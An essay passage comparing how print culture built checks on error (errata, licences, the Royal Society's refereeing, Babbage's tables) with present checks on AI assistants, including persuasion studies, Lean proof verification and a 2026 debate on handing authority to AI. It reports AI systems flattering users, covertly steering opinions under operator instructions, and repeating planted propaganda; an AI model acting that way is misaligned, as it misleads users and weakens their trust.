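On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hidden persuasion changed the answers of about 1 person in 100, too few to distinguish from no effect, compared with 21 in 100 for the open conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. If the hidden persuasion affected only the people who saw a mention, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

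Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much influence, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Their experiment is good evidence against the fear that an assistant could quietly change people's politics while helping them plan a holiday, but weaker evidence about subjects on which people already ask for advice. The social media test is a better guide to those subjects because the user raises them. Its effect was nearly half that of the open conversation, and much of the effect remained three weeks later.

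The same ability can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But models can also argue effectively for conspiracy theories, according to a paper cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Whether an assistant corrects people or misleads them depends a good deal on what its makers and operators want.

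### Who can change what an assistant tells people

Developers have the most control because they train the model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were about the same size and differed only in their later training. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points more, whereas using ten times the computing power to build a model would be expected to add only 1.6 points. OpenAI had not published the details of the training, so outsiders could not explain the difference. Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but the flattering update of April 2025 shows that training can produce behaviour the developer did not intend.

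Operators, the businesses that run a product built on a model, can change its answers through hidden instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI, which develops and operates Grok, blamed an unauthorized change to those instructions. Users noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. Velez and colleagues' chatbot shows that an operator could be much less obvious. It ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and the researchers made it argue against its users without access to the models' training. They also had another model check whether each mention of basic income fitted naturally, and removed some that didn't.

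Governments can require companies to change the answers their AI assistants give. Since August 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When journalists tested DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, it declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

A government can also try to influence foreign assistants by filling the web with text they may train on or find in a search. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, though few people visited the sites. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in 33% of its tests. This is evidence that the stories reached users, but the network's articles may not have caused this, since the same stories also circulated elsewhere.

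### Many presses and few assistants

Early modern printers made some of the same choices, but there were far more printers than there are major AI companies. If one refused a pamphlet, the author could try another. Printers often copied one another's mistakes, as the logarithm tables show, but each decided independently what to publish. A handful of companies now supply most AI answers, and each can change its assistant everywhere at once.

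If ten towns each had an independent 80% chance of suppressing a pamphlet, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. If a government wanted four AI companies to drop a subject, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all four would agree 41% of the time. A censor also had to find the copies people already owned, whereas users have no copy of the earlier version when a company changes its assistant.

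Control over AI is less concentrated than this suggests. No single government has authority over both the American and the Chinese developers, so the world as a whole looks more like the divided Holy Roman Empire. Users in a country that blocks foreign assistants, however, are closer to readers in Ming China. Some developers also release their models' files, so anyone with suitable computers can keep running an old version.

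Released models also spread the ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues improved a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, by generating at least twelve replies at each turn and picking the one that another program rated most persuasive. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A campaign group could therefore run a persuasive chatbot cheaply, but it would still have to get people to use it, and large companies have the advantage there.

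### From named editors to statistical consensus

Qadri and colleagues describe a deeper change in who is accountable for a summary of knowledge. Their example is the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*. Its editor, Denis Diderot, decided what to include and how to present it, and his critics could see and attack those decisions. An encyclopedia's authority came from people who had judged the material and had to answer for their judgment.

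One argument is that language models replace editorial authority with statistical consensus. Consensus here means that a claim fits a common pattern in the training text, whether or not anyone has checked it, rather than that people have argued and come to agree. Hiding who was responsible for a claim used to take effort, such as censorship or destroying records, but with AI answers it is hard to find out who is responsible even when nobody has hidden it.

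This contrast is slightly overstated on both sides. Many *Encyclopédie* articles were unsigned, and anonymous books were common wherever an author's name could be dangerous. An assistant's answers also reflect more than what is common in its training text. Grok's remarks about South Africa in conversations about baseball didn't come from a consensus on the web, and GPT-4o's flattery came from a decision about how to use ratings. People still do much of an editor's work when they choose the training text, write the hidden instructions and decide which subjects to avoid, but users can rarely see those choices or tell which employee made them. A newspaper that publishes an AI draft under an editor's name restores some accountability, provided the editor has checked the draft.

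### The dispute of November 2026

If AI systems become more reliable than people, the track-record argument seems to apply to decisions as well as beliefs. AI company leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that refusing to do so becomes irrational once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone. She quoted a February interview in which he favoured leaving "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

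Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball called the belief in a handover "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though he added that not all of them welcome it. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic, but the company replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

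Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

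Castro points out that the two sides' stated positions are close. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei also says he opposes one. Both companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Amodei's distinction usefully separates two kinds of authority. Someone can accept that an AI is more likely to be right about a tax policy and still deny that it has the right to impose one, since that right comes from voters. But a government could keep the formal power to decide and follow the AI's advice every time.

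Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Lange's argument against preemption, which means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's answer, is relevant to that fear. A minister who defers to an AI system in this way can sign the decision, but she can't tell when the system has missed something.

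## The institutions that countered print's failures

Between the 1460s and the 1830s, printers, governments, churches and scholars set up separate arrangements, usually to protect their own income or reputation. Some of these also protected readers, though nobody planned a system for making printed books reliable. Some people vouched for a book before it went on sale, others corrected it afterwards, and others helped readers find a second book to compare it with.

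### Privileges and the Stationers' Company

Printers worried most about being copied. A printer who had paid an editor and set a long text in type could lose sales to a rival who reprinted the result, so he had little reason to pay for careful editing. Governments responded with privileges, which gave one person the sole right to print something for a fixed number of years. In 1469 the Venetian government gave the German printer Johannes of Speyer the sole right to print books of any kind in the city for five years. He died within months, the right lapsed, and Venice became one of Europe's busiest printing cities. Later privileges usually covered particular books.

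A privilege had no force abroad. When the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius began publishing small-format editions of the Latin classics in 1501, printers in Lyon copied them. In 1503 he published a warning that listed the misprints in the Lyon copies, so that buyers could recognize them. By most accounts, the Lyon printers used his list to correct their next printings.

A privilege did not make a printer careful either. The king's printers, who held a royal privilege for English Bibles, printed the Wicked Bible. In 1641 the London bookseller Michael Sparke published a pamphlet complaining about how much such monopolies had raised the price of Bibles and other books.

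In England, most of the book trade's rules came from the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. Queen Mary gave it a royal charter in 1557, mainly to help her suppress seditious and heretical books. Hardly anyone outside the Company could print without special permission, and its officers could search any shop and seize illegal books. A member who wanted to publish a book paid a few pence to enter its title in the Company's register, and other members were then not supposed to print it.

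The register settled many disputes over who owned a title, but it gave buyers little assurance about the text. The printer James Roberts entered *Hamlet* in July 1602, yet two other men published a short, garbled edition in 1603. The right also belonged to the stationer, not the author, so a stationer with a bad copy could block a better one. Authors in England gained a legal right to their work only in 1710.

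The Stationers' Company's powers were useful to the government, which could control a small trade more easily than a large one. In 1586 the court of Star Chamber confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. In German cities, an additional printing firm cut book prices by about a quarter, so the English restrictions probably made books considerably more expensive. After the law supporting these restrictions lapsed in 1695, printers opened shops in provincial towns, and the first local newspapers followed within a few years.

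### Licences from Church and state

A licence was official permission to print a particular text. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to get a bishop's or inquisitor's approval for every book, and English governments required licences, with some gaps, from 1538 to 1695. From 1559 the Roman Church also published the Index, its list of forbidden books.

Licensers looked for heresy and sedition and were seldom concerned with accuracy. In her Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Palmer described letters in which inquisitors agreed that they need not ban Lucretius, because only learned people could read him and those readers would know which parts were false. Licensing could not stop pamphlets and worked unevenly on books.

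The Church allowed readers to keep some useful books once the offending passages were removed, and it wanted physicians to censor the medical ones. *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus*, a review in *Times Higher Education*, describes that effort as a miserable failure. Only one physician at Padua's famous medical faculty took an active part, and he was its least orthodox professor.

The Church censored Copernicus with a tool printers also used, the list of errata. In 1616 it suspended his book until someone corrected it, and in 1620 it issued a list of about ten changes for owners to make by hand. Most of them turned statements about the Earth's motion into hypotheses. The astronomer Owen Gingerich later examined some 600 surviving copies of the first two editions. He found that, even with the Inquisition behind the list, owners had corrected well over half of the copies that were in Italy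 at the time but hardly any elsewhere.

By Palmer's count, the Inquisition tried scientists over their science only 12 times, convicted three and executed one, Giordano Bruno. But a count of trials leaves out work that authors withheld. Macuglia (2020), in *Newtonianism and information control in Rome*, describes a monk, Celestino Galiani, who wrote several manuscripts on Newton's theories from 1708 onwards and published none. Caution was probably one of his reasons, since a document from the period describes the Inquisition's prisons in Rome as full.

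### The Royal Society's register and licence

Scientists who showed a discovery to others risked seeing one of them print it first. The secretary of the Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, therefore copied members' reports into a register, with the date, so that authors could later prove priority. Johns, in a passage reproduced in kfitz's *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, treats such arrangements as defences against piracy, which threatened a scientist's reputation as well as his income.

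The register was useful evidence, but the Society controlled it. When Newton and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus, the Society printed a collection of old letters from its records that favoured Newton. Newton, then the Society's president, drafted much of its verdict himself. Macuglia reports that Newton gave five copies of the collection to a visiting Italian scholar in 1713, probably to win allies abroad.

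The Society's charter also let it license books without going through the government's censors. At least two members of its Council were supposed to read each book first, but Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, show that this reading was usually casual. Between 1665 and 1708 the Society licensed about fifty books and its secretary's journal, and there is only one record of a refusal.

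The Society cared more about its reputation than about whether a book was right. Before licensing *Micrographia* (1665), a book of microscope observations, it asked the author, the physicist Robert Hooke, to leave out some speculations. He refused, so the Council made him print a notice that the Society was not responsible for them, which at least let readers know which claims were his alone.

### Correctors and editors

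Large printing houses employed learned correctors, who read proofs and often prepared the text. They caught many of the compositors' mistakes, though their wages added to the cost of a book and printers often hurried them. When they missed something, the printer could add an errata list. One of the earliest appeared in a Venetian edition of the Roman poet Juvenal in 1478, about 23 years after Gutenberg finished his Bible.

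A corrector could also introduce an error that no compositor would have made. In 1516 Erasmus published the first Greek New Testament to go on sale. His only manuscript of the Book of Revelation lacked its last page, so he translated the missing verses back into Greek from the Latin Bible. In one of them, Latin scribes had changed *ligno* ("tree") to *libro* ("book"), so Erasmus printed "book of life" where Greek manuscripts have "tree of life". The King James Bible of 1611 repeated the error.

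A better text was available almost at once, because scholars in Spain had printed the correct word in an edition of the whole Bible that went on sale around 1520. But that edition was expensive and only about 600 sets existed, compared with about 3,300 copies of Erasmus's first two editions, and later printers mostly reprinted Erasmus. English readers got "tree of life" in an official translation in 1881.

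By then scholars had a method for finding such mistakes. They compared a printed edition with as many manuscripts as possible and recorded every difference. In 1707 the Oxford scholar John Mill published about 30,000 differences between copies of the New Testament, which alarmed readers who had thought the text was settled. In the nineteenth century the German scholar Karl Lachmann became known for grouping manuscripts by the errors they shared, to work out which had descended from which. Babbage used the same reasoning when he traced the Chinese logarithm tables to Vlacq.

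### Babbage's rounds of comparison

Babbage's own table of the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 108,000 gives a rare measure of what repeated checking achieved. If each of the nine readings covered the whole table, his readers checked almost a million entries. They found 32 errors before the printer cast the metal plates and 8 more afterwards. Correcting a plate was much harder than changing loose type, because workmen had to cut out the wrong digit and solder in the right one.

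These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how many errors remained. Suppose the table began with N errors and the readers found the same share p of the remaining errors at each stage. Then

pN = 32 and p(N − 32) = 8

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 32p = 24, so p is 0.75 and N is about 43. On that assumption, three errors were left when the checking ended. The true number was probably higher, because the errors that survived the first stage would have been harder to see. Errors in the older tables that the readers used for comparison were even harder to catch, and at least one, in the logarithm of 52,943, got through.

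Babbage hoped to remove people from the process altogether with his calculating engine, which would also prepare the printing plates. The British government paid for it, and Lardner wrote in 1834 that one section could already do calculations. The government withdrew in 1842 after spending about £17,000. Two Swedes, Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard, built a smaller machine on the same principle. In 1857 they published a volume of tables that the machine had calculated and prepared for printing, 229 years after Vlacq's tables.

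### The *Philosophical Transactions*

A scientist who found a mistake in a colleague's book could correct it in a letter, which few people would see, or in a book of his own, which might take years. In March 1665, Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, gave scientists a quicker way to publish corrections when he founded the *Philosophical Transactions*, now the oldest scientific journal still in print. He compiled it, usually once a month, from letters, translations and extracts from other publications (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, *A History of Scientific Journals*, 2022).

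Oldenburg could print a claim and its criticism side by side. In the fourth issue he divided up a pamphlet by the French astronomer Adrien Auzout, who had criticized Hooke, and inserted Hooke's reply at the relevant point. When a correspondent in Hamburg sent him a new account of how pearls form, he asked what it was based on and printed the explanation he received. He often named everyone who had passed a report along, so that readers could judge how reliable it was. A letter took only eight to twelve days between London and Paris, so a criticism could appear within weeks.

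The journal belonged to Oldenburg, and it was expensive. Fyfe and colleagues put its price at a little over fourpence per printed sheet, while single-sheet newsbooks often sold for a penny. Even so, he complained in 1667 that he had never made more than £40 a year from it. Printers in the Netherlands and Denmark announced unauthorized Latin versions, and he feared that careless ones would damage his reputation.

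Many readers assumed that the Royal Society had approved whatever Oldenburg printed. He denied this in 1666, but the belief persisted. It gave the journal prestige and made the Society look responsible for papers that nobody there had examined.

### From committee votes to referees

In 1751 the botanist and actor John Hill, whom the Society had turned down as a fellow, published a mocking review of the journal's weakest papers. One paper from 1703 described how hunters in Ceylon waded up to their necks with clay pots over their heads and pulled waterfowl under by the feet. Hill proposed increasingly absurd improvements to the technique.

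The Society took over the journal the next year. Moxham and Fyfe explain that a Committee of Papers read short summaries and voted by secret ballot, without discussion, on what to print. This made it hard to blame any one person for a bad choice. Around 1800 the committee published about 65% of the papers that members had heard at meetings. Until 1957, every part of the journal carried a notice that authors remained responsible for their facts and reasoning.

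The committee could ask an expert for an opinion, but its minutes record only five such requests between 1780 and 1815. In 1830 two fellows, Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, attacked the system in print. Granville argued that 21 men could not judge papers in every branch of science. From 1832 the Society required a written report on each paper it printed in the *Transactions*. It borrowed the idea from the French Academy of Sciences, where members wrote joint reports and made them public. In London, referees disagreed too often to write jointly and were too polite to publish criticism, so within a year they were writing separate, confidential reports. By the 1850s only about 30% of papers submitted to the Society appeared in the *Transactions*, though many of the others appeared in its second journal.

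The Royal Society's *Transparency and equity have become central values in modern academic publishing* (2023) dates formal review to almost two hundred years after *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, though the referee reports of 1832 came 167 years after. Most other scientific journals did not use referees regularly until well into the twentieth century, and *Nature* made them standard only in 1973.

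It is unclear how much referees improved accuracy. They often cut weak introductions and speculative conclusions, and their comments helped authors revise. But Moxham and Fyfe find that the Society's referees were only occasionally concerned with whether results were reliable. They also judged originality and importance, and from the 1890s the Society asked them whether papers could be shortened or have fewer illustrations to save money. Science had become a profession before most journals used referees, so refereeing can't have been essential to its rise.

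Refereeing also had drawbacks. In 1845 the Royal Society's referees rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's theory of gases. The paper stayed in the archive until 1892, when Lord Rayleigh found it and had it printed. He thought learned societies were bound to hesitate over speculative work by unknown authors. Busy referees resented the time it took, and one complained in 1950 that more heavy refereeing would end his chance of doing real scientific work.

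Readers eventually treated publication as a guarantee of the results. The Cambridge Core Blog's *What was the function of early peer review?* (2018) explains that passing review became a mark of prestige for authors, even though the Society kept denying that it certified their results.

### Whether inquisitors invented peer review

In her podcast interview, Palmer dated refereeing much earlier, to the Inquisition. She said that after Galileo's trial in 1633, inquisitors decided they had a duty to check the truth of the books they were censoring. They repeated the books' experiments in a second laboratory and so, in her words, "effectively invented peer review". She credited the finding to Daniele Macuglia's dissertation.

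Macuglia's 2020 article, a revised chapter of that dissertation, supports part of her account. From 1707 or 1708, clerics in Rome repeated Newton's experiments on light in the Quirinal palace, then a papal residence. Galiani did much of the work. Francesco Bianchini, a senior churchman and astronomer, later brought better prisms from England. In 1714 a cardinal founded another academy and paid for its instruments. Macuglia suggests that the Church was interested in the new science partly because it wanted to control it.

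But the article describes no case in which anyone repeated an experiment to decide whether to license or ban a book. Galiani and Bianchini were scholars in an academy, and Macuglia says they worked more or less independently of the Church's oversight. Newton had already published his *Opticks* in London in 1704, so their findings could not have prevented its publication. Palmer was citing the whole dissertation, which may contain better evidence from the decades after Galileo's trial.

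Churchmen had tested printed claims even earlier. When Galileo announced in 1610 that Jupiter had moons, some critics called it nonsense. According to the Vatican Observatory, Jesuit astronomers had confirmed his discoveries by April 1611. This was replication, which happens after publication and can settle whether a result is real, whereas peer reviewers judge a paper for an editor before publication and seldom repeat its experiments. If inquisitors repeated experiments before licensing books, their review was more demanding than peer review, though they worked for an authority that could also imprison the author.

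### Catalogues, indexes and libraries

A correction doesn't help readers who don't know it exists. Lardner mentions the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard, who needed the squares of many sines to calculate tides for the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Printed tables of these squares were available, but Bouvard had not heard of them and calculated each square himself.

The Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner tried to solve this problem for all learned books. His *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545) listed about 10,000 works by some 3,000 authors in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, including works that survived only in manuscript. He often added a summary or an opinion. In 1548 he began publishing a subject guide to the same material, which also explained how to make an index by writing the entries on one side of a sheet, cutting them into slips and putting the slips in order.

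In *Too Much to Know* (2010), the historian Ann Blair shows that reference tools were older than print. Friars made alphabetical indexes to the Bible in the thirteenth century, and scholars complained about having too many books long before Gutenberg. Printing increased the number of books and the market for guides to them. One reference book, Theodor Zwinger's *Theatrum humanae vitae* ("Theatre of Human Life"), grew from about 1.8 million words in 1565 to 4.5 million in 1586. Such works saved time and brought conflicting authorities together on a page. They were also expensive, and compilers copied earlier compilers' mistakes along with their material. Critics complained that students read them instead of the originals.

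Guides to books were as useful to censors as to readers. The compilers of the Roman Index took names from Gessner's bibliography and then banned Gessner, who was a Protestant. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Index as a list of books the library ought to buy.

Reviews told readers what a new book contained and whether it was any good. The *Journal des Sçavans*, which began in Paris in January 1665, printed news and reviews. It lost its licence within three months and did not reappear for more than nine months. The *Philosophical Transactions* also described new books but generally avoided judging them, which was safer for the editor but less useful to readers.

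Libraries kept the copies that made comparison possible. Sir Thomas Bodley reopened Oxford's university library in 1602, and in 1610 the Stationers' Company agreed to send it a free copy of every new book its members printed. The agreement gave the public some benefit from a trade monopoly, though members often failed to send their books. Bodley wanted no almanacs or plays, which he thought a waste of shelf space. The library did receive the First Folio of Shakespeare in 1623, but seems to have disposed of it after the expanded Third Folio came out in the 1660s, and bought it back for £3,000 in 1906. Librarians had reasonably assumed that a newer edition replaced an older one. A library's copy could also perpetuate an error, as the Berlin Academy's uncorrected copy of the *Opus Palatinum* did.

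### How long the remedies took

The wait between a failure and its remedy varied from a couple of decades to several centuries.

| Failure | Remedy | Wait in years | Needed fixed copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprints in books, from about 1455 | Printed errata, by 1478 | About 23 | Yes |
| Rival printers in England, from 1476 | Charter of the Stationers' Company, 1557 | 81 | No |
| More books than a scholar could know of, from about 1455 | Gessner's bibliography, 1545 | About 90 | Yes |
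| Weak papers in the *Transactions*, from 1665 | Committee of Papers, 1752 | 87 | No |
| The same | Written referees' reports, 1832 | 167 | No |
| Vlacq's six errors, 1628 | Babbage's list, 1827 | 199 | Yes |
| Erasmus's "book of life", 1516 | Revised English New Testament, 1881 | 365 | Yes |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Few people in 1455 thought there were too many printed books, so Gessner's remedy was less late than it looks. The last two rows measure how long specific errors lasted, while most of the others measure how long it took to set up an institution. Some table-makers had corrected Vlacq's six errors before Babbage, and scholars knew the right Greek word centuries before 1881.

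Even so, remedies came soonest when the people who could provide them also suffered from the failure. Printers asked for privileges as soon as they had rivals, and an errata list was much cheaper than reprinting. The Royal Society ignored its weak papers for decades, until Hill made them embarrassing. A navigator using a wrong logarithm usually didn't know it was wrong, and had no such influence over the people who could correct it.

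Errata, shared indexes, bibliographies and the comparison of tables all depended on copies that matched closely enough for readers to cite them. Mill could publish his 30,000 differences because other scholars owned the same printed text and could look up each one. That text only had to be stable, so even Erasmus's mistakes were useful as a fixed point for comparison. In 1551 the Paris printer Robert Estienne made citation easier by dividing a New Testament into the numbered verses that Bibles still use. An index by page number works only for one edition, but verse numbers stay the same when a printer resets the text.

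Privileges and licences worked because officials could find the printer, and refereeing worked because an editor could refuse the author. None of these depended on identical copies. A referee needed only the manuscript, and in the later nineteenth century the Royal Society usually sent the same manuscript to two referees in turn to save the labour of copying it.

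## Present-day checks on AI assistants

The Royal Society published its journal for 167 years before it required written reports on the papers. AI assistants are a few years old, and most checks on them are newer. Companies and outside testers vouch for a system before its release, users and courts try to correct it afterwards, and citations point readers to a second source.

### Before release

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, so outsiders can show when an answer breaks a rule. For example, ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

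Companies also test accuracy, but a poor score need not delay a product. When OpenAI released its now outdated model o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model had given false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, twice the rate of the older o1. OpenAI's safety framework at the time made release depend on dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, and set no minimum for accuracy. Outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute and the American non-profit METR, also concentrate on dangerous abilities such as hacking, not on whether a model gives accurate answers about, say, drug doses.

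Laws deal mostly with labelling. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark AI output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI text on a matter of public interest must label it too, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. China has required visible labels and hidden markers on AI output since September 2025. Readers still have to judge whether a labelled text is accurate.

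### Correcting answers afterwards

Most assistants have a button for reporting a bad answer. The report goes to the company, which doesn't normally publish it or alert other people who may have received the same answer. European data protection law also lets people demand that false personal data be corrected, but this right is hard to apply to a language model. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about him but could not correct the date.

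A few people have taken legal action over false chatbot answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 in damages because its website's chatbot had misstated the refund rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2025 the American radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI over a false account, which ChatGPT had generated for a journalist, of a lawsuit accusing him of embezzlement. The court gave weight to the journalist's disbelief and to ChatGPT's warnings about errors. These two cases suggest that a business using a chatbot to advise its customers faces more legal risk from a false answer than a developer whose product carries a disclaimer.

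Repeated audits can show whether assistants are improving. The BBC assessed answers about its news twice, so it could report that the share with serious problems had fallen. Individual complaints could not have shown this. But an audit doesn't reach the people who received the faulty answers.

On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post once people who usually disagree with one another have rated them helpful. A 2025 study in *PNAS* found that users reposted a post about 46% less after a note appeared. Another analysis that year found that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared. Notes also need a fixed public post to attach to, and most AI answers have only one reader. Volunteers can, however, correct the replies that Grok posts publicly on X, as they can any other post.

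People also use assistants as fact-checkers. In a 2024 experiment, an early version of ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly marked a true headline as false, they believed the headline less. Today's models are more accurate, but the experiment shows that high average accuracy doesn't guarantee better-informed readers.

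### Finding a second source

Citations help only if they lead to the right page. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although the researchers had chosen excerpts whose source an ordinary Google search would find.

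Even an accurate citation leads only to a page the assistant has selected. Qadri and colleagues point out that people who search a catalogue or a list of results also come across things they weren't looking for and have to choose between conflicting claims. An assistant does the searching and choosing for them.

Provenance standards work better for pictures than for words. C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and Google support, attaches a signed record to an image or video of how it was made and edited. Text usually loses such a record when it is copied. Google's SynthID instead leaves a statistical pattern in the words Gemini chooses, which software can detect, though thorough rewriting or translation weakens it. The pattern can show that Gemini wrote a sentence, but not where the claim in the sentence came from.

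Some companies now keep old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the files of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This would let Anthropic question an old version again, but it gives outsiders no right to do so.

Wikipedia's editors are trying to protect the pages that citations lead to. In August 2025 they let administrators of the English edition quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. Enforcement depends on volunteers noticing AI-written text. Researchers at Princeton found that detection software set to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT flagged about 5% of new English articles from August 2024.

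### Formal proof checking

Edward Sang found Vlacq's errors by recalculating the logarithms instead of comparing printed tables. Proof checkers do something similar for mathematical arguments. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer. In Lean, a widely used checker, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each step, regardless of who wrote it.

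The largest proof to go through Lean is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians. In *Big mathematics*, a history of the project, Remmert and Waldecker discuss the role of trust and consensus in such an undertaking.

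In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, records that the agents started from a blueprint of the published argument and that the project drew on 715 papers and books. The Lean proof has 43.1 million lines of code, or about 2,900 for each page of the original, partly because Lean requires every step that a human reader would fill in.

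The work exposed many errors in the published articles, most of them small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables, and theorems missing a necessary condition. Another 34 were more serious departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team proved it another way. None of the 34 problems changed the final list of groups, whereas Vlacq's errors gave navigators wrong numbers. The company has set up a public errata page so that mathematicians who own the old articles can correct them, as readers of the *Nautical Almanac* once corrected Taylor's tables.

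### What a computer check leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If a programmer forgets to exclude zero, Lean will accept the statement as well-formed code, even though 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean would then reject any attempted proof.

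Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. Höhn (2026) separately built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*. If mathematicians proved in Lean that his groups match Axiom's, they would have a nearly independent check on those 15 definitions.

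Whether the code matches the written proof also matters. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. It has since retracted three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Of the 290 results that did have Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

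In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written one. A theorem can therefore be proved in Lean even if the article explaining it contains a faulty argument. They also prove that no general program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve.

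Checking a proof can also require expensive equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could run the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Every Lean proof relies on the same kernel, so a flaw there could become a common-source error. Lean's developers published an account of one such flaw in August 2026. Running proofs through a second, separately written checker reduces this risk.

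### Why few other subjects can use it

Formal verification works in mathematics because everything that determines whether a proof is valid can be written in code. It also works for some software, where programmers can prove that a program does what its specification says, although people still have to write the right specification. It cannot establish the correct dose of a drug, because that depends on what happens to patients. Nor can it verify news reports or most history, which also depend on events in the world.

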